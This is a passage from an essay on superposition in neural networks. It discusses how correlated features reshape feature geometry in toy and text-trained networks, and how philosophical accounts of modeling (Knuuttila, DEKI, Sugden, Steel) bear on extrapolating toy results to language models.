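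As features became more common, the pairs on the hexagon merged. None had merged when each pair was active no more than about 5 percent of the time. One pair had merged between about 5 and 15 percent, two by 20 percent, and all three from about 25 percent. A merged pair has a single direction, which stores the sum of its two features but not the difference between them.

When two rare features always appear together, with independent values between 0 and 1, their sum is the pair's first principal component, the direction along which the values vary most. It accounts for seven-eighths of the variance, so a network that stores only the sum loses little. Elhage and colleagues suggested that storing principal components and using superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favoring the first and sparsity the second.

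These experiments covered only very simple correlations. Each feature was correlated with a few others and independent of the rest, whereas a word in real text correlates to different degrees with hundreds of other words.

### Training the same network on text

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the copying network and replaced its synthetic data with text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and treated each word as a feature. A feature is 1 if its word appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. This bag-of-words representation ignores word order and repetition. The resulting dataset had about 1.6 million training samples.

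The researchers still know every feature in advance, as they did in 2022, but they no longer choose how often the features occur or which ones occur together, because both now come from Wikipedia's text.

The network's output for feature i shows what correlation can change:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own contribution, and the sum is interference. When features are independent, interference gives no information about whether feature i is active, so the network performs best when it keeps interference small or removes it with the ReLU. But interference between correlated features can be evidence that feature i is active, and Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

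A model can perfectly reproduce two features that share one dimension and always have the same value x if both directions are 1/√2, or about 0.71. Each output then gets x/2 from its own feature and x/2 from interference by the other. Opposite directions, the best choice for two rare independent features, would fail on every active input because the two features would always cancel.

The arrangement with constructive interference also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its two directions add up to 1, compared with 2 for the opposite directions. More generally, if the data vary along only m directions, the network can project its input onto those directions without losing information, however many features there are. The squared entries of W then add up to m. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature it stores, so the total for all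 n features is about n. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that would be ten times the total needed for projection.

Real text varies along more than m directions, so some harmful interference remains, and the network still needs its ReLU.

### December and Christmas

In one trained network, the word "Christmas" alone produces an output of only about 0.2, although the correct value is 1. Words such as "December" and "day" supply much of the rest. This interference from other words brought the output closer to 1 in 81 percent of the validation samples that contained "Christmas".

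A passage about December could produce a false "Christmas". A negative bias and the ReLU suppress most such errors. The arrangement of the months also helps, because their directions lie roughly on a circle and nearly cancel when all twelve are present. A passage that lists every month therefore adds little to the output for "Christmas".

Words about the Beatles depend on context even more. The network outputs almost nothing for "Beatles" or a band member's surname when the word appears alone, yet it explains more than half of these words' variance in ordinary samples. It does this partly by inferring each word from the words that usually appear with it, so it will tend to miss a band member's name in an article on an unrelated subject.

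This changes what it means for a network to store a feature. In the 2022 networks, a direction of almost zero length meant that a feature was missing. Prieto and colleagues found that words the text network could barely recover, with less than 30 percent of their variance explained, still formed meaningful clusters with related words. A researcher who sees such a cluster can conclude that the network has learned which words occur together, but not that it can tell them apart.

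### Twelve features in a cycle

The text data differ from the 2022 data in several ways at once: the features are correlated, they are either on or off, and some are far more common than others. Prieto and colleagues studied correlation more directly, using twelve synthetic features that stand for months. For each sample, they picked a point in the year, blurred it a little and made nearby months more likely to be active, so January often occurs with February and rarely with July.

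They trained networks with and without a ReLU while changing the number of dimensions. The linear network always stored the leading principal components, which put the months on a circle. The ReLU network's arrangement depended on how much room it had:

| Dimensions | Arrangement in the ReLU network |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | A circle, as in the linear network |
| 6 to 10 | Antipodal pairs |
| 12 | A direction at right angles for each feature |

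Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve features can form antipodal pairs without interference between the pairs. This is probably why the change happens there, although Prieto and colleagues don't derive it.

If the directions for the 12 months in the two-dimensional circle are equally long, each has a squared length of 1/6, since the squared lengths sum to 2. Each month's input then contributes only a sixth of its value to that month's output, and most of the output has to come from neighboring months. A linear decoder can recover such features to the extent that the data are two-dimensional. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for cases where directions overlap but a decoder without a ReLU can still recover the features to a chosen accuracy.

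The antipodal pairs from the earlier sweeps therefore still appear in correlated data, but only over part of the range. A researcher who trained this network with eight dimensions would see the pairs and might conclude that correlation makes no difference, while one who used four dimensions might conclude the opposite. Seeing the pattern requires varying both the correlation and the number of dimensions.

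### Clusters and circles in text

In the full text experiment, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning, with separate clusters for verbs, proper names and sports. A cluster of science words had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions. Prieto and colleagues saw the clusters on flat maps drawn by a program designed to keep neighboring points together, and two other mapping programs gave similar results.

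The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. The researchers found the same circle when they computed the principal components of the month words from the text, without training a network. A linear reader recovered 98 percent of the months' variance, and no two months were at right angles, so they met the definition of linear superposition.

Using a fairly lenient threshold, the researchers counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 that needed a nonlinear reader in a network with 800 dimensions. So filtering is still common in text, and the 2022 account of it is incomplete rather than wrong.

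The amount of linear superposition also depends on the block size, which the researchers set at 20 lines or paragraphs. Larger blocks contain more words that belong together, so fewer principal components account for most of the variation, and a linear reader can reproduce more of the network's output. The clusters and circles also appeared with blocks of ten on a second collection of web text, and in a small two-layer transformer. But that transformer's task was to report which words had appeared so far, which is much closer to copying than to predicting the next word.

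Language models contain similar structures. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It also shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Its inputs had no correlations, but it still formed circles. Sines and cosines are useful for this kind of addition, and when the researchers removed the directions that encoded them, accuracy fell from 100 to 3 percent. A circle of months in a language model could therefore come from the statistics of text, from the usefulness of circles for calculating dates, or from both.

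There is separate evidence for the statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word embeddings learned from such statistics place month k at a position whose leading coordinates are proportional to

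(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

The predicted arrangement is a circle, and it also matched the arrangement in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the proof to other symmetries, including one that gives a spherical arrangement of stars and planets.

Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence that contained two months and recomputed the embeddings. The circle remained when the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, since "snow" can link December to January even if no sentence names both. The months' positions therefore depend on correlations across much of the vocabulary, which experiments with isolated pairs of features could not have shown.

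Circles may not be typical of language models. A comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* reports that in a search of about 2,000 clusters of features in Mistral 7B, only the days of the week and the months looked clearly interesting. The title of *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) indicates that even the circle of weekdays is in dispute.

### Weight decay on two kinds of data

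Weight decay seems to have opposite effects on independent and correlated features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used independent features and found that strong weight decay removed superposition. Prieto and colleagues used text, whose features are correlated, and found that weight decay preserved the overlapping clusters that otherwise faded in networks with more dimensions.

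The results are compatible because weight decay penalizes large weights, not superposition as such. Filtering needs weights with a total squared length of about 1 per stored feature, so storing many features this way incurs a large penalty when weight decay is strong. Projecting the data onto the m directions along which they vary most incurs a smaller penalty, because the total squared length is only m.

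If the features are independent, the m directions the network keeps are the m features that vary most. It stores these at right angles and drops the rest, so there is no superposition. If the features are correlated, each direction combines many features. The network can then give thousands of words short, overlapping vectors with the same total squared length.

The two groups would also count the features in the same network differently. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its direction is longer than 1/2. This works well for their data because nearly all the lengths are close to 0 or 1. But in the two-dimensional circle of twelve months, each direction has a length of about 0.41, so their count would be zero. A researcher who used this count on a network trained on text could mistake linear superposition for no superposition.

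Researchers could test this explanation with one more sweep. They could shuffle each word separately across the text samples, which would keep its frequency but destroy its correlations with other words. If the explanation is right, strong weight decay should then make the network drop most words instead of clustering them.

### Superposition without scarcity

All of these experiments except the twelve-dimensional one gave the network fewer dimensions than features. The usual explanation of superposition depends on this shortage, but Butterworth (2025), in *Superposition Without Compression*, suggested that superposition may be the default even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. Butterworth argued that only a tiny fraction of the weight settings with low loss have one feature per neuron, so training is unlikely to reach them.

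Lucius Bushnaq replied that this confuses superposition with polysemantic neurons, and Butterworth accepted the correction. Rotating features together makes neurons polysemantic at almost every angle without making the features interfere. Counting solutions explains why neurons are often hard to interpret, but it gives no reason to expect feature directions to overlap.

Lecomte and colleagues have better evidence, from networks in which random starting weights assigned several features to one neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, they add that regularization or noise can lock in this sharing. Suppose a network has 256 features and 4,096 neurons, and the random starting weights determine which neuron each feature settles on. Each of the 32,640 pairs of features has a one in 4,096 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about eight pairs should collide. In half of these, the two features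 have weights of the same sign, and training separates them. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the ReLU removes the interference and nothing pushes the features apart. About four neurons should therefore end up with two features each, and trained networks roughly matched this count.

Whether this is superposition depends on the definition. The usual one requires a network to encode more features than it has dimensions, and this network doesn't. But Shi and colleagues note that a definition based on overlap and recovery can apply even when features don't outnumber dimensions. Here, the two features point in opposite directions, and a ReLU can recover both.

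The result also depends on the data. In that experiment only one feature was active at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes occurred together, two with opposite signs would cancel, and training would favor separating them. This fits the twelve-month network, whose features did occur together and, with twelve dimensions available, were all at right angles. But that network also lacked the regularization that ties features to single neurons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. So far, there is good evidence that features can share neurons by accident, but little that overlapping directions are the default when a network has enough dimensions to keep features separate.

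### How researchers chose what to change

The results of the sweeps with independent features hold for such features, but they don't extend to all data. Prieto and colleagues changed the data, trained the same kind of network again, and showed that interference isn't always harmful and that networks don't always arrange features to keep it small. They didn't need a language model to show this, and they could explain why it happened because they could still inspect every weight. They learned by building and manipulating a model, as Knuuttila describes.

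But researchers could not tell from the 2022 network alone that independence was the assumption to change. Its designers had also chosen the distribution of feature values, the squared error, the single ReLU, and one matrix for both writing and reading, and researchers could have spent years varying these. Elhage and colleagues suspected that correlation mattered because they knew that features of real data occur together. Later, interpretability researchers found clusters of related features and months arranged in circles in language models, although the toy networks had led them to expect features spread as far apart as possible. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from Apollo Research, argued that superposition did not explain where features lie in real networks. Prieto and colleagues start from the same mismatch, and months are an obvious place to look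 for correlation.

A defender of the representational account can say that the researchers improved the toy network by making its data more like the text that language models learn from. Knuuttila can reply that the researchers learned about constructive interference from the rebuilt network, which is still very unlike a language model because it ignores word order and predicts nothing. Both descriptions fit, because the experiments explain how correlation changes the arrangement of features, but researchers needed observations of real models to know that this was worth explaining.

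## What licenses the step to real models

Suppose a researcher trains several hundred toy networks and finds that they store more features per dimension when the features are rarer. To draw a conclusion about a language model from this, the researcher has to explain exactly what the claim about the language model is, why this result should carry over rather than the pentagons and plateaus that the same kind of network also produced, and why anyone should believe the claim.

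These questions need separate answers, but they are easy to confuse because people often say things like "sparsity leads to superposition" without specifying which networks they mean. Elhage and colleagues were as certain that their toy networks contained pentagons as that they contained overlapping directions, but they were much less sure that the pentagons would carry over to real networks. Researchers therefore can't use their certainty about a toy result to decide whether it applies to real networks.

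### Knuuttila's answers

On Knuuttila's account, the question modelers start with limits what they can claim at the end. Tobin asked whether money could lead income in an economy where money has no causal role, so his result was about what is possible. Elhage and colleagues asked whether a trained network can store more features than it has dimensions, and their answer is about trained networks in general. Anyone making a claim about a particular language model has to formulate it separately.

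Knuuttila distinguishes between dynamical fidelity, which concerns a model's output, and representational fidelity, which concerns the causes of that output. A researcher might claim only that a language model's loss falls with width as a toy network's does, which is a claim of dynamical fidelity. The claim that it falls for the same reason is one of representational fidelity and needs more evidence, because a theory based on averaging independent errors predicts the same fall.

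She offers less help with choosing which results to carry over to real models. She warns in general terms that idealizations both help and harm, because they let scientists study some questions while overlooking others, as the independent features in the 2022 data did.

A modeler can act on this warning by changing the assumptions made for convenience and checking which results still hold, which philosophers call robustness analysis. With two equally important features and one dimension, sharing was better when activity was below 1/3, 1/2, 4/7 or 1, depending on the values the features take and whether the network can output the average of a feature it ignores. Sharing is better for rare features in every version, so that result is a better candidate for carrying over to real models than any of the four thresholds. But all four calculations assume that the features are independent and that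 the network encodes them as directions, so their agreement is not evidence about networks where either assumption fails.

Knuuttila justifies believing a claim about a target by triangulation with other evidence. She gives no rule for weighing this evidence, and researchers need one when findings point in different directions. For example, Gorton and Lewis found signs that adversarial training reduces superposition in image classifiers, while Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes increases the number of features.

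Probability theory supplies part of a rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Evidence supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Overlaps that shrink as 1/m, for example, are weak evidence that training produced superposition, because random directions also have them. If two findings each favor a claim by 4 to 1 and their possible errors are independent, together they favor it by 16 to 1. But Gorton and Lewis relied on sparse autoencoders, and so did Bereska and colleagues. Even if their results had agreed, the second would have added less support than an independent finding if the same flaw in the tool had affected both.

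### Whether triangulation brings representation back

A defender of the representational account can object that triangulation works only if the toy network and the language model have something in common. If outside researchers repeat a sweep, a mathematician solves the smallest case exactly, and all the results agree, that is good evidence about toy networks. It is evidence about a language model only if the language model also has sparse features, too few dimensions for them, and a nonlinear step for reading them. The defender argues that saying both networks have these properties amounts to saying that the toy network accurately represents the language model in these respects. If so, Knuuttila's account still depends on representation, even though it doesn't start from it.

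She replies, in part, that she never ruled this out. She accepts that triangulation can show that a model represents its target, and objects only to assuming this from the start.

Philosophers often describe modeling as surrogate reasoning, which means studying one thing to draw conclusions about another. In a later lecture in Berlin, *Surrogate Reasoning*, Knuuttila (2023) argued that the discussion has been too narrow because philosophers have tended to merge surrogate reasoning with representation. She wants them to look beyond one model and one target, and to include the analogies and other relations among the many objects scientists construct, as well as the relations between those objects and features of natural and social systems.

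Research on superposition involves many such relations. Researchers use the formula for two features to understand what trained toy networks do. They design sparse autoencoders on the assumption that activations are sums of sparse directions, test the autoencoders on synthetic data, and then use them to estimate the features of language models. In most of these steps, nobody treats a toy network as a representation of a language model. For instance, when sparse autoencoders with nearly random directions scored almost as well as fully trained ones, researchers learned about the tests used on autoencoders, not about the accuracy of any toy network.

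Knuuttila returned to this point in a handbook chapter, *Artifactual Approach to Modeling* (2024). In a passage that Sartori quotes, she calls the model-target pair "too restrictive a unit of analysis" and declines to assume that representation must come before success.

Knuuttila (2010) had earlier suggested that when a model has no fixed tie to a target, scientists typically learn from it indirectly, by reasoning from its results to the underlying mechanisms they are interested in. For example, a researcher might see polysemantic neurons in both toy networks and language models and infer that superposition causes them in both. This kind of reasoning is risky because, as Tobin's model shows, different mechanisms can produce the same result. Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident.

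Knuuttila's reply answers the view that a model must depict a target to be useful. But however many intermediate objects researchers use, they can draw a conclusion about a language model only if something they found in one of those objects also holds for the language model, perhaps in a changed form. Knuuttila could call this a relation between an artifact and a feature of the world, and her critics could call it partial representation, but both would need the same evidence for it.

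### Denotation, exemplification, key and imputation

In reply, Sartori defends representation using the DEKI account, which the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen developed. DEKI stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation, the account's four conditions.

A model denotes a target if it stands for the target, as a name stands for a person. It exemplifies a property if it has the property and also draws attention to it. A fabric sample in a curtain shop exemplifies its color and material, because customers want to know about these, but it doesn't exemplify the property of having arrived by boat, even if it did. A key is a rule for converting the exemplified properties into properties that the target might have, and imputation is the act of attributing the converted properties to the target.

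Because of the key, the model and the target don't have to be similar. A chemist can tell how acidic a liquid is from the color of litmus paper, though a color is nothing like a level of acidity. Economists can treat a very short cycle in the Phillips–Newlyn machine as a long period in a national economy. If a property carries over unchanged, the key is an identity key.

A target may lack a property that a model's users impute to it. In Sartori's example, someone reads a treasure map correctly but finds no treasure at the X. The map still represents the place, but inaccurately. A model is accurate about certain properties if its users impute them to the target with a proper key and the target has them.

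Sartori uses these distinctions to answer Knuuttila's and Sanches de Oliveira's objection that representation doesn't explain why models succeed. Sartori agrees that being a representation doesn't guarantee success, but argues that when a model succeeds, it does so partly because scientists interpreted it well, it exemplified useful properties, and the key converted them into properties the target has. Sartori finds the alternative explanation, that scientists build models to answer questions, "terribly general". The complaint is fair, but Sartori's own explanation applies only after we know that the target has the imputed properties, which a researcher still deciding whether to trust a toy network doesn't yet know.

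In the 2024 chapter, Knuuttila grants that the DEKI account goes further than other user-based accounts in explaining what makes modeling rewarding. Her reservation is that it still relies on imputing features of a model to a target, even though its supporters accept that some models have no target. Sartori considers it an advantage that the account allows for such models.

Sartori also discusses ways of using models without representing a target. In preparative experimentation, biologists develop a technique on one organism before applying it to another. Researchers who test sparse autoencoders on synthetic data similarly hope to carry over a method rather than a fact about features. But Sartori notes that if a technique depends on a lot of theory, scientists also have to assume that the two settings match in the relevant respects. A sparse autoencoder that recovers independent features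 well, for instance, may do worse when features are correlated.

For Tobin's model, Sartori suggests a key that produces claims about how a real economy could work under certain conditions. Nguyen (2019), in *It's Not a Game*, interprets toy models similarly. Schelling's checkers reliably end up segregated, and Nguyen takes this to show that a city whose residents have even weak preferences about their neighbors is susceptible to segregation. It would be rash to conclude that every such city will become segregated. On this reading, a toy model can be as accurate as a complex one, because its users give up precision in exchange for generality.

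### A key for sparsity and superposition

A key for "sparser features bring more superposition" has to begin with the toy result. Let r be the number of stored features per dimension, and let p be the activity of the features. In the sweeps with many more features than dimensions, r = f(p), where f rises as p falls, apart from plateaus such as the one at r = 2. The key must then translate each term:

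| Toy network | Language model |
|---|---|
| A position in the input list | A property of text that the model encodes |
| Activity p | The fraction of words for which the property is present |
| Importance | How much worse the model predicts the next word when it can't use the property |
| The m hidden numbers | The activations of one layer |
| A direction of length about 1 | A direction from which later layers can read the property |
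| Retraining with a smaller p | A comparable layer or model whose features are rarer |

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "represent" that can be confused here. In the functional sense, common in AI research, a pattern of activations is a representation because of what it does in the network. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of models, a model represents a target outside itself. A direction can represent a feature functionally within a toy network whether or not the toy network represents a language model.

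The researcher also has to decide how much of the function f to carry over. At least three keys are possible:

- With an identity key, the researcher claims that r = f(p) holds for language models with the same f. This implies that layers store exactly two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity.
- With a key that preserves only the order, the researcher claims that if two layers differ only in how rare their features are, the layer with the rarer features stores more per dimension.
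- With a susceptibility key, the researcher claims that a layer with more useful features than dimensions is susceptible to superposition, and more so if the features are rare.

All three keys start from the same toy networks, and examining the weights more closely won't show which key to use. Choosing a key makes the researcher's claim definite but doesn't give a reason to believe it. The engineers with the model ship could trust their key because a separate study supported it.

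A weak enough key can make almost any model accurate. For example, a researcher could translate "five features form a pentagon" as "some language models have more than five features". The imputed claim is true, but it would have been true whatever the toy network had done. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a key before they look at the target, and by making sure that key would have translated a different toy result into a different claim.

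Susceptibility claims need particular care because, if a layer has no superposition, someone can still say that it was susceptible but something prevented it. People can test whether a glass is fragile because they know what should happen if they drop it. A comparable test for a language model would be to train two versions on text that differs only in how rare certain features are, and check whether those features overlap more when they are rarer.

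Sartori doesn't claim that a key justifies an imputation, and distinguishes two ways a conclusion can be correct. It is internally correct if the user has interpreted the model properly, which depends on the key and on the assumptions used to build the model. It is externally correct if the target has the imputed property, and the justification for this always lies at least partly outside the model. When scientists can't check the target directly, Sartori recommends asking whether the model follows from well-confirmed theories and whether its results fit those of other models and existing scientific knowledge. This is nearly the same as Knuuttila's triangulation, so the two largely agree about where to find reasons to believe a claim about a language model.

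### Credible worlds

The economist Robert Sugden tries to explain what makes such a conclusion reasonable. He thinks a model like Schelling's describes an imaginary world, and that the gap between it and the real world "can be filled only by inductive inference" (quoted in Hoyningen-Huene, 2018, *Sugden on Economic Models*). Someone who has seen mild preferences lead to segregation in several cities might expect the same in another. Sugden thinks people can reason in much the same way from a model world to a real one if the two are significantly similar. The model world should also be credible, meaning that it could be real.

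Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, asks what credibility means here. Sugden compares it to the credibility of a realistic novel. In the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff's version of this idea, a model world is credible if it has no contradictions and events in it follow plausibly from the setup. Sjölin Wirling objects that a story can meet this standard and still describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police rely on people who can foresee crimes, and readers can find the story coherent even if nobody could have this ability. Credibility is therefore a guide to what is possible only for someone with the right background knowledge, and supporters of the idea haven't specified what that knowledge is or how people acquire it.

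Toy networks in superposition exist, so we can conclude that superposition is possible in a trained network without judging credibility. But Sugden also wants to draw conclusions about actual targets, and coherence helps little with those. The 2022 experiments suggested that features in language models would spread as far apart as possible. That extrapolation failed, even though a world of independent features is coherent.

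Background knowledge gave some warning, since Elhage and colleagues distrusted some of the geometry for its elegance. They were right to distrust it, but they could not work out from this what the real geometry would be.

The prediction that loss falls roughly as 1/m with width m has been more successful, since the language models Liu, Liu and Gore examined came close to it. Some of the toy networks had negative weight decay, which is not a normal way to train a language model, but the exponent doesn't depend on it. Judging the toy networks by their credibility could therefore have misled researchers into dismissing the result.

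### Comparing mechanisms

In 2008, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a more definite procedure, which he calls comparative process tracing. Scientists first work out how a mechanism operates in the model. They then identify the stages where the model and the target are most likely to differ in ways that matter, and compare the two at those stages.

One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from molds that grow on peanuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. In both animals, the liver turns the poison into a reactive substance that can damage DNA, but mice have an enzyme that quickly makes this substance harmless. Toxicologists deciding which animal is the better guide to humans can therefore concentrate on how well human liver cells dispose of the substance. Humans are more like rats in this respect.

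Steel's procedure has to avoid what he calls the extrapolator's circle. Scientists seem to need to know how the target works before they can tell whether the model resembles it in the relevant respects. But if they already knew how the target works, they would not need the model. The toxicologists avoid the circle because they can study one step in human cells without first knowing whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

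The successful prediction about loss fits this procedure well. In the toy network, every feature has a direction, and the average squared overlap between directions shrinks as 1/m. These overlaps cause interference, so the loss falls at the same rate. If tokens are the features, researchers can check the directions and overlaps in a language model's output matrix and count how common each token is without knowing how the loss falls. Random directions would overlap as much, but that doesn't matter here because the prediction requires only that the overlaps shrink at the right rate. The comparison leaves out the language model's other layers.

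Steel's procedure could also have prevented the failed extrapolation about geometry. The features in the 2022 networks spread apart because they were independent, and researchers can test for independence by counting words in ordinary text. But they would first have had to suspect that independence was the assumption to check, and for that Steel's procedure relies on background knowledge, just as judgments of credibility do.

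The circle is harder to avoid when the claim is that the middle layers of language models store more features than they have dimensions, which is the claim interpretability researchers care about most. Researchers can check parts of the toy network's mechanism in a language model. They know which nonlinear functions the model contains. They can count many properties of text and confirm that most are rare, without knowing exactly which ones the model encodes. They can also change the model's activations along a direction and measure how much worse its predictions become. But they can't find out whether its features outnumber its dimensions without a list of those features, and they studied toy networks because they didn't have that list.

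Researchers may be able to test for the mechanism without a complete list of features by looking for one of its later effects. If two features overlap, activating one should slightly change how later layers process the other. Researchers can test this on pairs of candidate features, although they would have to show that the effect comes from the overlap and not from a useful connection between the features. Even many positive results would not establish how many features there are.

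### Can occur, does occur, occurs to this degree

Researchers also need more evidence for stronger claims. They need less to say that superposition can occur than to say that it does occur in a particular model, and they need the most to say how much of it there is.

A single case of the right kind is enough to show that something can occur. Sjölin Wirling points out that there are broader and narrower kinds of possibility. Showing that faster-than-light travel is possible in some very broad sense wouldn't refute the claim that the laws of physics forbid it. Similarly, a toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions refutes the claim that trained networks never do this, but not the claim that networks trained to predict text never do. To refute the second claim, researchers need a closer case, such as a working language model with planted features.

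A susceptibility claim is somewhat stronger than a claim that something can occur, because it concerns what would happen to an actual target under certain conditions. It doesn't imply that those conditions hold or that nothing else interferes.

To show that superposition occurs in a language model, researchers need evidence from that model, such as finding more directions than dimensions, each with its own effect on behavior. They can use toy networks only to decide what to look for. To claim that superposition is common in language models, they need evidence from a range of typical models and layers, not just one layer of one model.

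Claims about degree are the hardest to justify. Researchers have to measure the same quantity in the toy network and the language model, and they need a key that relates the two numbers and has worked in other cases. The loss exponent comes closest to meeting these requirements. Nothing comparable exists for the number of features per dimension, and even the two counts that Bereska and colleagues made for one layer of Pythia-70M differ almost fourfold.

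The kind of claim researchers need depends on what they want to do. Knowing that polysemantic neurons occur in the model is enough reason to be cautious about labeling a neuron after its most obvious meaning. But to use a list of the model's features to rule out harmful behavior, as Elhage and colleagues hoped to do, researchers would have to know how many features there are or have some other way to tell when the list is complete.
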